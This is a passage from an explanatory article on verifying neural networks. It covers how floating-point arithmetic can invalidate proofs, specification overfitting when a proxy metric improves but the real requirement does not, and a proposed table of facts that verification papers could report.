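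One of those programs implements softsign, x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, the program returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and a slightly smaller number for an x slightly above 15. A proof that softsign is monotonic over the real numbers would therefore be correct, but the running program would still violate monotonicity.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues state such conditions well. For each certified network, they list the permitted inputs, what happens outside them, and a check the caller can run with little computation. They also name common settings that invalidate the proofs, such as 16-bit arithmetic and Winograd convolution. Their maze network is exact for up to 1.39 million steps in 32-bit arithmetic, but goes wrong from step 684 in 16-bit arithmetic.

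### When the metric improves and the requirement does not

Even a sound measurement can give the wrong network a high score. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every image. A verifier can immediately certify that it is robust everywhere, but on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, it would be right 10% of the time.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) named this kind of problem. The paper distinguishes a requirement, such as fairness, from a specification, a measurable stand-in for it. Specification overfitting occurs when training improves the chosen measure but makes the system worse at its task or on other specifications. The term also covers less extreme cases than a constant classifier. For example, a network can learn to resist one kind of change to its input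 but become more sensitive to another, and a paper that reports only the improvement will show progress.

Roth and colleagues examined 74 highly cited papers that measured a specification other than task performance. Of these, 62 also tried to improve it, and 48 studied how that affected other measures. But 59 gave no advice on how developers should use the specification, and only one gave a concrete recommendation for improving the system as a whole. Roth and colleagues argue that regulation could make the problem worse. They read the EU's AI Act as assuming that every requirement has an accurate measure and that changing a system to meet that measure won't harm its overall performance. A company would then have good reason to optimise the measure without checking much else.

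Publishing more measurements would not prevent this, but it would make it visible. It would also allow comparisons between lines of work that currently report different things. *Science of Safe AI* asks for shared benchmarks, which take years to agree on. A minimum set of facts in each paper would be easier to adopt:

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The exact formula for training and the one for verification | The two often differ |
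| Domain | The inputs covered, and the arithmetic and software that run the network | A proof may fail outside them |
| Verified share | The shares of cases proved and refuted, separately from attack results | Failed attacks are not proofs |
| Timeouts | Their share of all cases | Leaving them out can inflate the verified share |
| Task accuracy | Accuracy of the same network on ordinary data, and its result on a related requirement it did not train for | A useless network can satisfy a specification |
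| Compute | Time and hardware for tuning, training and verification | A new method may win only because its developers tuned it more |

Timeouts are easy to overlook. The published rate for the DL2-trained MNIST classifiers was 20.51% because it excluded them; including them gives 14.6%. Both rates are correct, but readers need the counts of proofs, refutations and timeouts to compare the result with one from another verifier or time limit. Researchers should also report the tuning budget separately from other compute and, where that budget allows, publish several configurations, as Kaulen and colleagues did with their Pareto fronts.

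The format needs some adjustment for other systems. For a controller, the verified share would be the part of the state space where the proof holds, and the task measure might be how quickly the system settles. For a Seldonian algorithm, the verified share would be replaced by the permitted failure probability and how often the algorithm returns no model. For a language model that follows written rules, the verified share would be blank, but its developers could still report the prompts, the grader and how often different graders disagree. This would at least stop readers from mistaking a compliance rate for a proof.
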